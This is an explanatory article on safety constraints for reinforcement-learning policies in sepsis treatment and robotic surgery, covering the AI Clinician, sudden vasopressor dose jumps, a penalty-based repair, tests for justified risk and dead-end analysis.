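# Safety constraints on learned clinical and surgical decision policies

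## Treatment and surgical policies learned from data

A learned clinical policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps a patient's clinical record to the next treatment, such as a drug dose, fluid rate or ventilator setting. A learned surgical policy maps the view of the operating field to the next movement of an instrument. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) surveys clinical policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, blood-sugar control and cancer treatment. Most of these policies have been studied only on past records.

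A policy chooses actions, whereas the risk scores that hospitals already use estimate how likely a patient is to die. Each action changes the patient's condition, which the policy then uses to choose the next action, so an error can affect later decisions. Safety constraints are conditions that a policy must satisfy in addition to performing well, such as a limit on how fast a dose may rise or a region of the abdomen that an instrument may not enter. Researchers have built more of these policies for sepsis than for any other condition.

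### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. In septic shock, the circulation also fails, and fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

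Clinicians watch mean arterial pressure most closely. This is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), and it depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow. If it drops too far, organs receive too little blood. Clinicians raise it mainly with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, which constrict the vessels. The usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, also pushes blood held in the veins back towards the heart, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains. Too much fluid can overload the body, and too much constriction can cut off blood to the fingers or the gut.

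Studies in this field also often use blood lactate and the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). Blood lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. The SOFA score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades, so a higher total means more organ failure.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. They recommend an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets, and suggest 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. The panel rated the evidence for the fluid volume as low in certainty and the evidence for giving fluids before a vasopressor as very low. If blood flow is still inadequate after the initial fluid, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive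 approach to giving more. This leaves many dosing decisions to clinicians' judgement, and researchers hoped that records of past patients could help with them.

### One patient, three decisions

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg, arrives in intensive care with septic shock. Her doctors set her doses every four hours. To keep the arithmetic short, her treatment record ends after twelve hours.

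| Hours | State at the start | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Pressure 54 mm Hg, lactate 4.2 mmol/L, SOFA 9 | 2,100 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4–8 | Pressure 58 mm Hg, lactate 3.6 mmol/L, SOFA 9 | 250 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min | 0 |
| 8–12 | Pressure 66 mm Hg, lactate 2.4 mmol/L, SOFA 7 | 100 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min | +100 if she is alive at 90 days, −100 if not |

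The *state* is the description of the patient used to make the choice, and in practice it includes dozens of measurements. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the result of a step was, and in this example it depends entirely on the last row. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible state.

Reinforcement learning fits a policy to maximize total reward. In the notation of *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), the total for one patient is R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, with one reward for each interval in the patient's history. Most systems add *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 for survival two steps after hour 0 is worth 0.99² × 100 = 98.01 at hour 0. A smaller γ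 gives later rewards less weight. If the final reward comes at the last of eighteen four-hour steps (three days), it keeps about 84% of its value at the first step with γ = 0.99, but only about 17% with γ = 0.9.

*Value* is the expected discounted total reward from a given state under a policy. If 80% of patients like this one survive, her value at hour 0 is 98.01 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 58.8. Actions can also be ranked by value. Suppose that at hour 4 the survival rate estimated from the records is 80% after the norepinephrine dose in the table and 85% after a larger one. The actions then have values of 59.4 and 69.3, and a policy fitted to maximise value gives the larger dose. Her blood pressure in the hours after that dose affects the comparison only through its effect on whether she is alive at day 90.

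### The design of the AI Clinician

Much of the work on sepsis uses one collection of records, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds more than 60,000 anonymised intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, and qualified researchers can obtain it. The best-known policy built on MIMIC-III is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Many later systems copied its design, but researchers still dispute the evidence that its doses are better than doctors'.

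The team selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. They divided each admission into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each block held 48 variables covering age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the drugs and fluids already given. The team excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because doctors no longer chose those doses to keep the patients alive, and training on them would have made the policy worse.

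A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar measurements, and each group became one state. Two extra states marked the end of the record, one for death and one for survival. The team divided each treatment into five levels, "none" and four bands of increasing dose, which gives 25 possible actions. The top band for fluid began at 530 mL per four hours, so the 2,100 mL that the patient above received in her first four hours would fall in the same band as 600 mL.

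Next came a table of transitions. For each state and action, the team counted which states patients had moved to four hours later and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often. The reward was +100 for a patient alive at 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with γ = 0.99. The worth of an action *a* in a state *s* is then

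Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, T is the probability of reaching it, R is the reward for arriving there and V is the value of carrying on from it. The algorithm began with a random policy, calculated these values, switched each state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the cycle until nothing changed. The team did this for 500 different clusterings, each fitted to 80% of the admissions, and used the remaining 20% to choose among the results.

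Two features of the model's design matter for safety. It has no memory beyond the current state, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. It also uses long time steps of four hours. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, concedes that this is "quite coarse" and describes it as a compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

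In the same reply, the team defends its choice of reward. Trials had shown that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can worsen survival, so the team rewarded only survival, the outcome that matters to patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes an alternative that rewards survival but also subtracts points along the way for a high or rising SOFA score and for rising lactate. Under that scheme, the invented patient would start losing points on her first day. These intermediate penalties give the policy feedback on individual steps, which a survival-only reward does not, but they also steer it towards numbers that may be poor stand-ins for recovery.

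### Records, simulators and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning became famous through games, where a program can lose a million times while learning to play well. A program can't learn to dose norepinephrine this way, because it would have to try doses that doctors already believe to be wrong, on patients who might die of them, and then wait 90 days to score each attempt. Zhao allows for cautious learning in live use where an action is low-stakes and reversible, such as sending a reminder to a phone. Drug doses and instrument movements don't meet those conditions.

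One way around this is to learn from fixed records, as the AI Clinician did. The records show only what doctors chose and what happened next. The algorithm can compare two doses in a given patient state if doctors used both in that state, but it learns almost nothing about doses they avoided. Researchers call the records' coverage of states and doses *support*, and it limits what anyone can claim about a policy learned from records.

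A *simulator* lets a program learn by trial and error on virtual patients, so its mistakes harm no real ones. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) describes one built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using much the same steps as the AI Clinician. An action is available in a state only if it occurs there at least a set number of times in the data, and the builders removed any state that had no such action. Because the simulator is a summary of the same records, it can't provide information about treatments missing from them.

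*Imitation learning* fits a policy to reproduce experts' actions, without using a reward. The simplest form is behaviour cloning. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) uses a neural network that takes a sepsis patient's state and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the network to make the doctors' recorded actions as probable as possible. The paper uses three dose levels per drug instead of five, giving nine combinations, so that each would appear often enough in the data. A cloned policy reproduces the experts' bad habits along with their good ones. Sepsis researchers mostly use cloning to model current practice, but in surgery the clone can be the policy itself.

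### Surgical policies

In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small incisions with long instruments and a camera. With a surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and motors move the instruments. For a policy that controls the robot, the state is the camera image together with the position of each instrument. The action is a small movement that shifts the tip by a millimetre or so, rotates it slightly, or opens or closes the jaws. A demonstration is a recording of each image and movement as a surgeon does the task. SRT-H, an experimental robot that carries out steps of gallbladder removal, learned by imitating such demonstrations.

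Surgical policies differ from treatment policies mainly in how fast they make decisions. A dosing policy with four-hour steps makes eighteen decisions in three days, while a surgical policy that issues ten movements a second makes that many in less than two seconds. A doctor can consider a suggested dose and ignore it, but nobody can approve individual movements at that rate. Surgical errors also cause damage sooner, and a cut is harder to reverse than a dose.

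### Degrees of authority

How much this matters depends on how a policy's output is used. A policy has the least authority when researchers use it only to generate hypotheses, by looking at where its doses differ from doctors' doses and asking why. The AI Clinician began this way. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept and wrote that it was nowhere near ready to set doses directly.

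A policy may instead *advise a clinician*, who makes the final decision, but the advice can affect that decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients on a screen. When the doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those doctors chose for the same patients without it.

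At the next degree, the policy *acts under supervision*, changing the pump rate or moving the instrument while a person watches, ready to stop it. At the highest degree it *acts alone*, and nobody is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect. Some medical software, such as that in pacemakers, already acts alone. But as Habli and colleagues point out, developers have kept such software tightly defined so that its behaviour is predictable, and in robot-assisted surgery clinicians have kept direct control of the tools. A policy fitted to thousands of records has no comparable specification that an engineer could check line by line.

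Zhao argues that a policy should require stronger evidence when its actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. By that standard, a robot that cuts tissue may need stronger evidence than a program that suggests fluid doses, even though a person oversees both. Setting the requirement for either first requires deciding which actions are unsafe, who has the authority to decide that, and what evidence is enough to use the policy on patients.

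## How a policy with good average outcomes can contain dangerous steps

A policy's value measures the outcomes of whole courses of treatment, averaged over many patients. A single step is unsafe if the dose given to a particular patient at that moment exposes her to serious harm that another dose would have avoided. Her eventual outcome doesn't show whether the dose was safe, because patients sometimes survive reckless doses and sometimes die after faultless treatment.

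A very cautious policy could therefore be safe at every step and still result in more deaths than a less cautious one. For learned policies, a high value combined with unsafe steps is more worrying, because the algorithm maximises value and researchers usually report it. A 2020 sepsis study clearly shows this combination.

### Sudden dose changes in a sepsis policy

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for one kind of unsafe step, a large change in vasopressor dose from one four-hour block to the next. They rebuilt the policy from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the 2017 design that subtracts points for a worsening SOFA score or rising lactate, and trained it on MIMIC-III. A neural network uses 47 facts about the patient to score each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and the policy picks the highest-scoring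 one. Survival to 90 days earned +15 and death −15.

The vasopressor doses came in five levels. To measure changes, the team treated every dose in a level as equal to the level's median.

| Level | Range (µg/kg/min) | Median (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

The largest possible change in dose is 0.786 µg/kg/min, between level 0 and level 4 in either direction. Doctors usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 µg/kg/min high, and they rarely go above 1.0. For the hypothetical 70 kg patient, whose doctors started her on 7 µg/min, a jump from level 0 to level 4 would raise the dose from zero to 55 µg/min in a single decision.

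The team then found the largest one-step change for each of 2,160 patients whose records they had kept out of training. The maximum change occurred at some point for 57 patients (2.6%) under the doctors' recorded doses and for 756 (35%) under the learned policy. Yet the policy's estimated value was 10.9, against 7.16 for the doctors. The doctors' figure averages rewards from the records, while the policy's is a prediction from a model fitted to those records and could be wrong. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, reports 60 patients with the maximum change under the doctors' doses, rather than 57.

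The policy passed another common check. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the policy would have recommended, and the team read this as a sign that the policy was effective. But the comparison is made separately for each dose, so its result would be the same no matter how much the recommended dose changed from one block to the next.

The 35% figure describes how the policy responds to recorded histories and is not an estimate of how many patients would suffer a jump if doctors followed it. The team fed the policy the states that patients reached under their doctors' doses, not the policy's, and compared each recommendation with the next. If a doctor had given the top dose at hour 4, the patient's blood pressure at hour 8 would have been different, and perhaps the next recommendation as well.

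The records also don't show how quickly doctors changed the dose within each four-hour block. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) explains that, in the line of work the team built on, the recorded dose is the highest one in the block. A nurse who goes from zero to 0.8 in small steps over three hours leaves the same record as one who does it at once, so some of the doctors' 57 cases may have been gradual increases. The policy's advice has the same gap, since it gives a level for the next four hours but not how to reach it. A pump that took its setting straight from the policy would lack the judgment a nurse would probably use to change the dose sensibly.

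### Why a sudden change can injure a patient

Norepinephrine acts and wears off fast. Its half-life, the time its concentration in the body takes to halve, is seconds or minutes. If the half-life is two minutes, about 3% of the drug is left ten minutes after the pump stops.

A patient on a high dose depends on the drug to keep her vessels constricted. If the dose drops from level 4 to zero, the vessels relax within minutes, and her blood pressure can collapse before her own circulation or her nurse can compensate. This is acute hypotension, and Jia and colleagues list stroke, kidney failure and heart attack among its possible results. A sudden large dose tightens the vessels quickly. Her blood pressure can rise too high, and her heart, which the drug also stimulates, has to pump against much higher resistance and may lose its normal rhythm. The possible results Jia and colleagues list for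 a sharp rise in dose include hypertension, arrhythmia, stroke, raised pressure inside the skull and fluid in the lungs.

Doctors avoid both by *titration*, which means changing the dose a little, watching the blood pressure, and changing it again. The team studied only the vasopressor because intravenous fluid has a half-life of hours, so an abrupt change in the fluid rate takes much longer to have an effect.

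### How the jumps got into the policy

A patient can receive a sudden dose change even when no learned policy is involved. The 2021 analysis lists 19 possible causes, including a kinked drip line and a nurse's calculation error. Five are in the model itself: the features in the state, the reward, the loss function used in training, the training settings and the training data. The list should also include the coarse dose levels.

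Jia and colleagues attribute the dangerous steps to policies that consider only the patient's current state. That state did include the vasopressors a patient had received, but it had no feature for how much the dose had just changed. Grouping similar patients, as the AI Clinician does, can obscure even a recorded dose, because patients on no vasopressor and patients on a high dose can land in the same group.

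Suppose that 100 recorded patients in one state received the top dose of a vasopressor. Ninety were already on that dose, and 72 of them lived. The other ten had been on no vasopressor, and five of them lived. Suppose also that the jump from zero to the top dose caused the second group's lower survival. The algorithm pools the two groups, which gives 77% survival. If a moderate dose in the same state has 70% survival, the algorithm selects the top dose for everyone in that state, including patients on no vasopressor, whose survival on it was 50%.

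*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* used five dose levels, one for zero and four that split the non-zero doses into groups with equal numbers of records. High doses are rare and spread out, so the top group covers a wide range. The medians of levels 3 and 4 are 0.516 µg/kg/min apart, so moving up one level can increase the dose by more than an amount doctors already call high. A doctor who wants to go from 0.30 to 0.40 has no matching action, because both doses are in level 3. Similarly, a rise from 0.46 to 1.0 counts as no change because both doses are in level 4.

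Coarse dose levels make the jumps bigger, but finer doses don't remove them. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports that a later policy that can output any dose still changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 21.00% of its actions, compared with 2.45% for physicians.

The reward does not depend on how quickly the dose changes. Two courses of treatment over three blocks can deliver almost the same total amount of drug, one by giving 0.27 in each block and the other by giving 0, 0.786 and 0. If SOFA score, lactate and survival are also the same, the two courses earn the same reward. Ten minutes of dangerously low blood pressure in the middle of a block does not lower the reward unless it shows up in one of those three measures.

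The policy also incurs no penalty for changing the dose, so tiny differences in score can produce large differences in treatment. For example, the network might score "no vasopressor" at 9.01 and the top dose at 9.00, and four hours later a slightly different lactate reading might reverse the order. The two scores are nearly equal both times, yet the recommendation changes from no vasopressor to the top dose. Doctors in that position would leave the dose roughly where it was.

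The AI Clinician also had no constraint outside its reward to stop such steps. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that Jia identified the lack of any hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients survive under their doctors' care. A learned policy gives 900 of the patients slightly better doses, which raises their survival from 80% to 85%. It gives the other 100 an abrupt jump in dose, and their survival falls from 80% to 60%. Average survival across all 1,000 still rises, from 80% to 82.5%.

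| | Survivors under doctors | Survivors under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients with better doses | 720 | 765 |
| 100 patients with a sudden jump | 80 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 825 |

With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and no discounting, the value rises from 60 to 65. The policy is better on average, but it has also killed 20 people whom ordinary titration would have saved. If the jumps had caused strokes that the patients survived, the value would be higher still, because this reward is the same for a disabled survivor as for a healthy one.

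If its estimates included those 20 deaths, the algorithm would drop the jumps, because 845 survivors is better than 825. The problem doesn't show in the reported value because that value is an average. The policy keeps the jumps because the algorithm can't detect the harm from the records. Few patients had a jump, the state doesn't distinguish them from other patients, and the reward leaves out most of what happened to them.

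### The repair and its result

Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They added a feature to the state that recorded the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous one, and they added a penalty to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. The new loss was

L = E[(target − Q(s, a))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0).

Here Q(s, a) is the network's score for an action, and the target is the reward just received plus the discounted score of the next step. The λ₁ term comes from the 2017 design and penalizes scores beyond ±20. In the new λ₂ term, V is the dose the network recommends minus the dose in the previous step. This term is zero unless the change exceeds 0.75 µg/kg/min.

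After retraining, 170 of the 2,160 test patients (7.87%) had the maximum change, down from 756. The repaired policy's estimated value was 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors and 10.9 for the original policy, so it had lost about three quarters of the original's estimated advantage. Gentler dosing may have caused this loss, but the original estimate may also have overstated the advantage.

A 77.5% reduction is large, but 170 patients is still three times the doctors' 57. The 2021 paper requires that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice" and concludes that the repaired policy meets this requirement, which is a generous reading of "close".

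The threshold is also generous. A move between level 1 and level 4 changes the dose by 0.746 µg/kg/min, just under the limit, so it incurs no penalty and doesn't count as a sudden change in the results. A policy could improve its figures by jumping to 0.786 from 0.04 instead of from 0, which would make no difference to the patient. But the doses reportedly became much smoother overall, so this probably isn't the main reason the figures improved.

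A more basic problem is that the λ₂ penalty, as the equation stands, adds to the loss without affecting how the network learns. A neural network learns from *gradients*, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly. The training program moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. V depends on which action has the highest score. Suppose the top dose scores 9.0 and the runner-up scores 8.5. If a small adjustment lowers the top score to 8.9, the recommendation stays the same, and so do V and the penalty, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty can change only where two actions tie, and there it jumps and has no gradient.

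The paper's description of the new term suggests a different formula, one that penalises "the output Q-values", meaning the scores themselves, when the recommended dose jumps. A penalty multiplied by the score of the action that caused the jump would have a gradient and could push that score down. If the team's code followed the equation rather than this description, the improvement came from something else.

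The new feature is the most likely reason for the drop in jumps, because it let the network distinguish patients whose dose had just changed from those whose dose was steady. The repaired policy also prescribed vasopressor less often, 24% of the time compared with 38% for the original and 15% for the doctors, which gave it fewer chances to start or stop the drug abruptly. But if jumps had fallen only in proportion to use, about 477 patients would still have had one, so lower use explains the drop only if the policy reduced the top dose more than other doses.

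Chance could also have contributed to the difference between the original policy and the repaired one, since Jia and colleagues report only one of each. Retraining a network with different inputs can produce a noticeably different policy. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* argues that if a treatment policy is highly sensitive to a modelling choice, either that choice matters or the policy deserves little trust. Training several networks with only the feature, several with only the penalty and several with neither would show which change was responsible.

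### Whether later sepsis policies have the same fault

The 2020 study tested a 2017 design on hospital records that end in 2012, and its figures apply only to that design. Four years later, Fang and colleagues found the same fault in a policy with a different algorithm and no dose levels. The 21.00% they report is more than eight times the physicians' rate in the same comparison. It is a share of all actions, so it can't be compared with the earlier study's 35%, which is a share of patients. *ICU-Sepsis*, which presents a simulator modelled on the AI Clinician, also warns that policies based only on the current state may make many sudden vasopressor changes.

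In the main safety check of the AI Clinician, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested it against four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure is already high. The original AI Clinician chose one of these hazardous actions at 20,079 of 984,269 decision points, slightly fewer than the doctors' 21,489. All four hazards concern the dose at a single moment, so none covers a jump from no vasopressor to the maximum in a patient with a pressure of 60 mm Hg and normal fluid levels. A policy can therefore do better than doctors on these hazards and still do far worse on sudden dose changes, and the check doesn't show whether the AI Clinician does.

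Newer policies may tend to recommend less treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) fitted policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and almost all of them most often chose no vasopressor and little fluid. That may mean fewer jumps in dose, or that patients who need a vasopressor don't get it. The study's charts show how often each policy chose each dose but not the order of the doses, so they aren't enough to tell which. Counting jumps requires only each patient's recommendations in sequence, so any team with a policy and a set of test records could publish the count.

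## When a risky step is justified

Clinicians often accept danger now for a benefit later. Surgeons wound patients to treat them, and cancer drugs kill healthy cells along with diseased ones. A policy that avoided every dangerous step would be useless for many patients and would leave some to die of treatable illness. The sepsis policies' sudden dose changes are a problem because a slower change would usually have brought the same benefit with less danger.

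### Four tests

Four tests separate a justified risk from an unsafe step. They apply to one patient at one moment, with the information available then.

1. *Benefit.* The expected benefit to the patient outweighs the expected harm.
2. *Alternatives.* No safer route gives the same benefit.
3. *Recovery.* The patient can still recover afterwards, or the benefit outweighs the loss of that possibility.
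4. *Consent.* The patient has agreed to the risk, or would agree if she were able to answer.

An incision for gallbladder removal usually passes all four tests. The wound is certain, but it heals, and the operation ends repeated attacks of pain and infection. Surgeons prefer a few small incisions to one long one when both would work because of the alternatives test. A later cut in the same operation can still fail. If the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the small duct that drains the gallbladder, cutting it brings no benefit and causes an injury that may never fully heal.

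Intubation means putting a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can breathe for the patient. The sedatives can lower the patient's blood pressure, and a failed attempt can starve the patient of oxygen within minutes. Intubation passes the benefit test when the patient's own breathing is about to fail, and the alternatives test when oxygen through a mask is no longer enough. Patients this ill often can't speak for themselves. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the notes of a sepsis patient whose family had asked for full support, including intubation if necessary. Doctors intubated the patient as breathing began to fail. Soon afterwards the patient's blood pressure dropped, and they started a vasopressor to raise it. The patient later died, but that doesn't show that the intubation was a mistake.

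Chemotherapy harms almost everyone who gets it, and some of the harm, such as infertility or nerve damage, can be permanent. A good chance of cure can outweigh that harm. Consent matters most when the gain is small. If two patients with the same cancer are offered three extra months of life, one may accept the side effects and the other may refuse. Both can be right, so no single weighting of survival against suffering suits every patient.

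For the hypothetical patient with a blood pressure of 58 mm Hg, a jump from no vasopressor to the top dose fails the alternatives test, because titration can raise her pressure just as far with less risk. Her consent to intensive care doesn't plausibly cover an extra risk of stroke with no added benefit. If her pressure suddenly fell to 30 mm Hg, the same jump might pass, because her brain could be damaged while the nurse raised the dose gradually. A ban on all large increases would therefore be wrong in some emergencies.

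The alternatives test resembles admissibility in statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose actions using sample data. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, explains that a treatment rule is inadmissible if another performs at least as well on average in every state of the world the clinician thinks possible, and strictly better in at least one. A clinician can discard an inadmissible rule without deciding how likely each state is, so people can agree to reject it more easily than other bad choices. The emergency jump is harder to judge because the gradual increase is safer if the patient can wait but worse if she can't.

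### A worked comparison

Suppose a procedure kills 2% of patients immediately, and 10% of those who survive it die later. Without the procedure, nobody dies immediately, but 15% die later. The total risk with the procedure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%, below the 15% without it, so the procedure passes the benefit test. On mortality alone, it would pass with any immediate risk below about 5.6%.

Now suppose a gentler version has an immediate risk of 1% and the same later risk.

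| Deaths among 1,000 patients | Immediate | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Original procedure | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| Gentler version | 10 | 99 | 109 |

The original procedure still saves 32 lives compared with doing nothing, but it is no longer justified, because it leads to nine more deaths than the gentler version. If the gentler version were also less effective, with a later risk of 12%, it would lead to about 129 deaths in total, and the original would again be the better choice.

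A learned policy can make this comparison only among the actions on its list. The sepsis policies choose one dose level for each four-hour block, so raising the dose gradually over twenty minutes isn't an option. Such a policy could miss this gentler option even if it estimated the effects of every listed action perfectly.

### The argument that constraints are redundant

A policy that maximises value seems to do this weighing already. It would choose 109 deaths over 118, and 118 over 150. A safety constraint would then either change nothing, because it blocks a step the policy would never choose, or harm patients, because it forces the policy to take a lower-valued step.

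This reasoning is sound if the reward includes every harm, the predicted consequences are right, and expected value is the correct attitude to risk.

The reward usually leaves harms out. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* notes that researchers typically develop and evaluate these policies with a single reward function, and in sepsis that function is often survival alone. Deducting points for strokes or kidney failure would improve the reward where the records contain the harm and someone can set a suitable penalty. But choosing the penalty is difficult. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty per stroke means that saving one life outweighs causing up to six strokes. A dose limit also implies a trade-off, but a doctor can judge that a particular jump in dose is unacceptable without assigning a penalty to every stroke.

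Another way to obtain the reward is to infer it from what doctors did. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* points out that this approach assumes the recorded decisions were optimal.

Predictions can go wrong because doctors' choices depended on facts missing from the data. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give insurance status as an example and warn that such hidden factors can make a policy's estimates too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds to the overestimation, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose every common dose has 80% survival in thousands of records, while a rare dose has a true survival rate of 70% but only ten recorded patients. There is about a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten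 survived, in which case the policy would prefer the rare dose.

A safety constraint can be based on evidence that is missing from the hospital records. Doctors know from pharmacology and bedside experience how fast norepinephrine wears off, so a gap in the records doesn't undermine that knowledge. The constraint is still a prediction that the blocked step does harm, and it could be wrong, as the policy's estimates could. Designers could also improve those estimates, for example by marking down actions with few records. If they built the doctors' knowledge into the policy's model of the patient, the constraint would be redundant, but writing that knowledge as a limit is usually much easier.

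Killian and colleagues also observe that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is risk-neutral, meaning it seeks the highest average return and ignores the spread. For example, one treatment might always lead to a result scored 60, while another leads to 100 for 65% of patients and −10, representing severe disability, for the rest. The second has the higher average, 61.5, but many patients would sensibly choose the first.

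The best reply is that the scores are wrong for those patients. If severe disability scores −30, the second treatment's average falls to 54.5 and expected value favors the cautious choice. I find no good answer to this reply when the only outcomes are life and death, because a higher chance of survival is then better for cautious and bold patients alike. With graded outcomes, though, the reply requires each patient's own scores, and the sepsis policies use one reward for everybody.

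An average over many patients also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the sudden jump fails the benefit test for each of the 100 who had it, and the others' gains don't change that. A perfect policy would distinguish the two groups, so this is partly the prediction problem again.

The redundancy argument therefore holds if the reward and the model are perfect. When they aren't, a constraint is worth having if the evidence that a step is harmful is stronger than the policy's evidence that it helps. Otherwise, the argument is correct that the constraint leads to more deaths.

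### Dead ends

The recovery test depends on knowing when a patient can no longer recover. A *dead end* is a state from which a bad final outcome follows whatever anyone does next. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea for programs that learn by exploring, and tested it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, among others. A player can make a fatal mistake and keep moving for some time before the game ends, with nothing to mark when the game became unwinnable.

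In their 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to intensive care. They gave up on finding the best treatment from limited records and tried instead to find treatments to avoid. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The algorithm then works backwards. The score of a treatment, Q_D(s, a), is the average over the states that might come next, counting −1 for death and otherwise the best score available from the next state. Without discounting, a distant death counts as much as an immediate one, so the score is a probability with a minus sign:

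−Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D.

F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the next step, and P_D is the probability that she enters a dead end instead. M_D is the probability that she avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. The sum of the three is the lowest achievable probability of death after the treatment. It is 1 for every treatment if the patient is already in a dead end.

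Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to a dead end and a 5% chance of killing the patient at once. In the remaining 65% of cases, the best care still leaves a 10% risk of death. Then −Q_D is 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.065 = 0.415.

The *treatment-security condition* limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, the policy may choose the treatment with probability at most 1 − λ. In the example λ is 0.35, so the limit is 65%. Nobody can observe P_D directly, but the paper proves that a policy meets the condition if it keeps

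π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing treatment *a* in state *s*. This gives a slightly stricter limit of 58.5%.

The condition makes more sense for a program exploring a game than for a doctor. It lets a policy choose a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end up to one time in five, even if a harmless alternative exists. A policy that always gives the same treatment in the same state, as the AI Clinician does, chooses that treatment with probability 1, so it could meet the condition only with treatments that carry no risk of immediate death or a dead end. That would rule out a lifesaving intubation with a 1% risk. In a dead end, the condition limits every treatment's probability to zero, although the policy has to choose something. The condition is based on each treatment's danger alone, without comparing it with the alternatives, so it can't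 replace the other tests.

The score also adds less to ordinary value than it may seem to, because minimising the probability of death is the same as maximising survival if patients either die or recover. Learning dead ends therefore doesn't fix a reward that leaves out strokes. Its advantage is that the security guarantee can hold even when learning is much less accurate. Under certain assumptions, only the scores of dead ends have to be right, and the others only have to err on the pessimistic side. The paper acknowledges that neural networks may break the assumption of pessimism, because they tend to overestimate.

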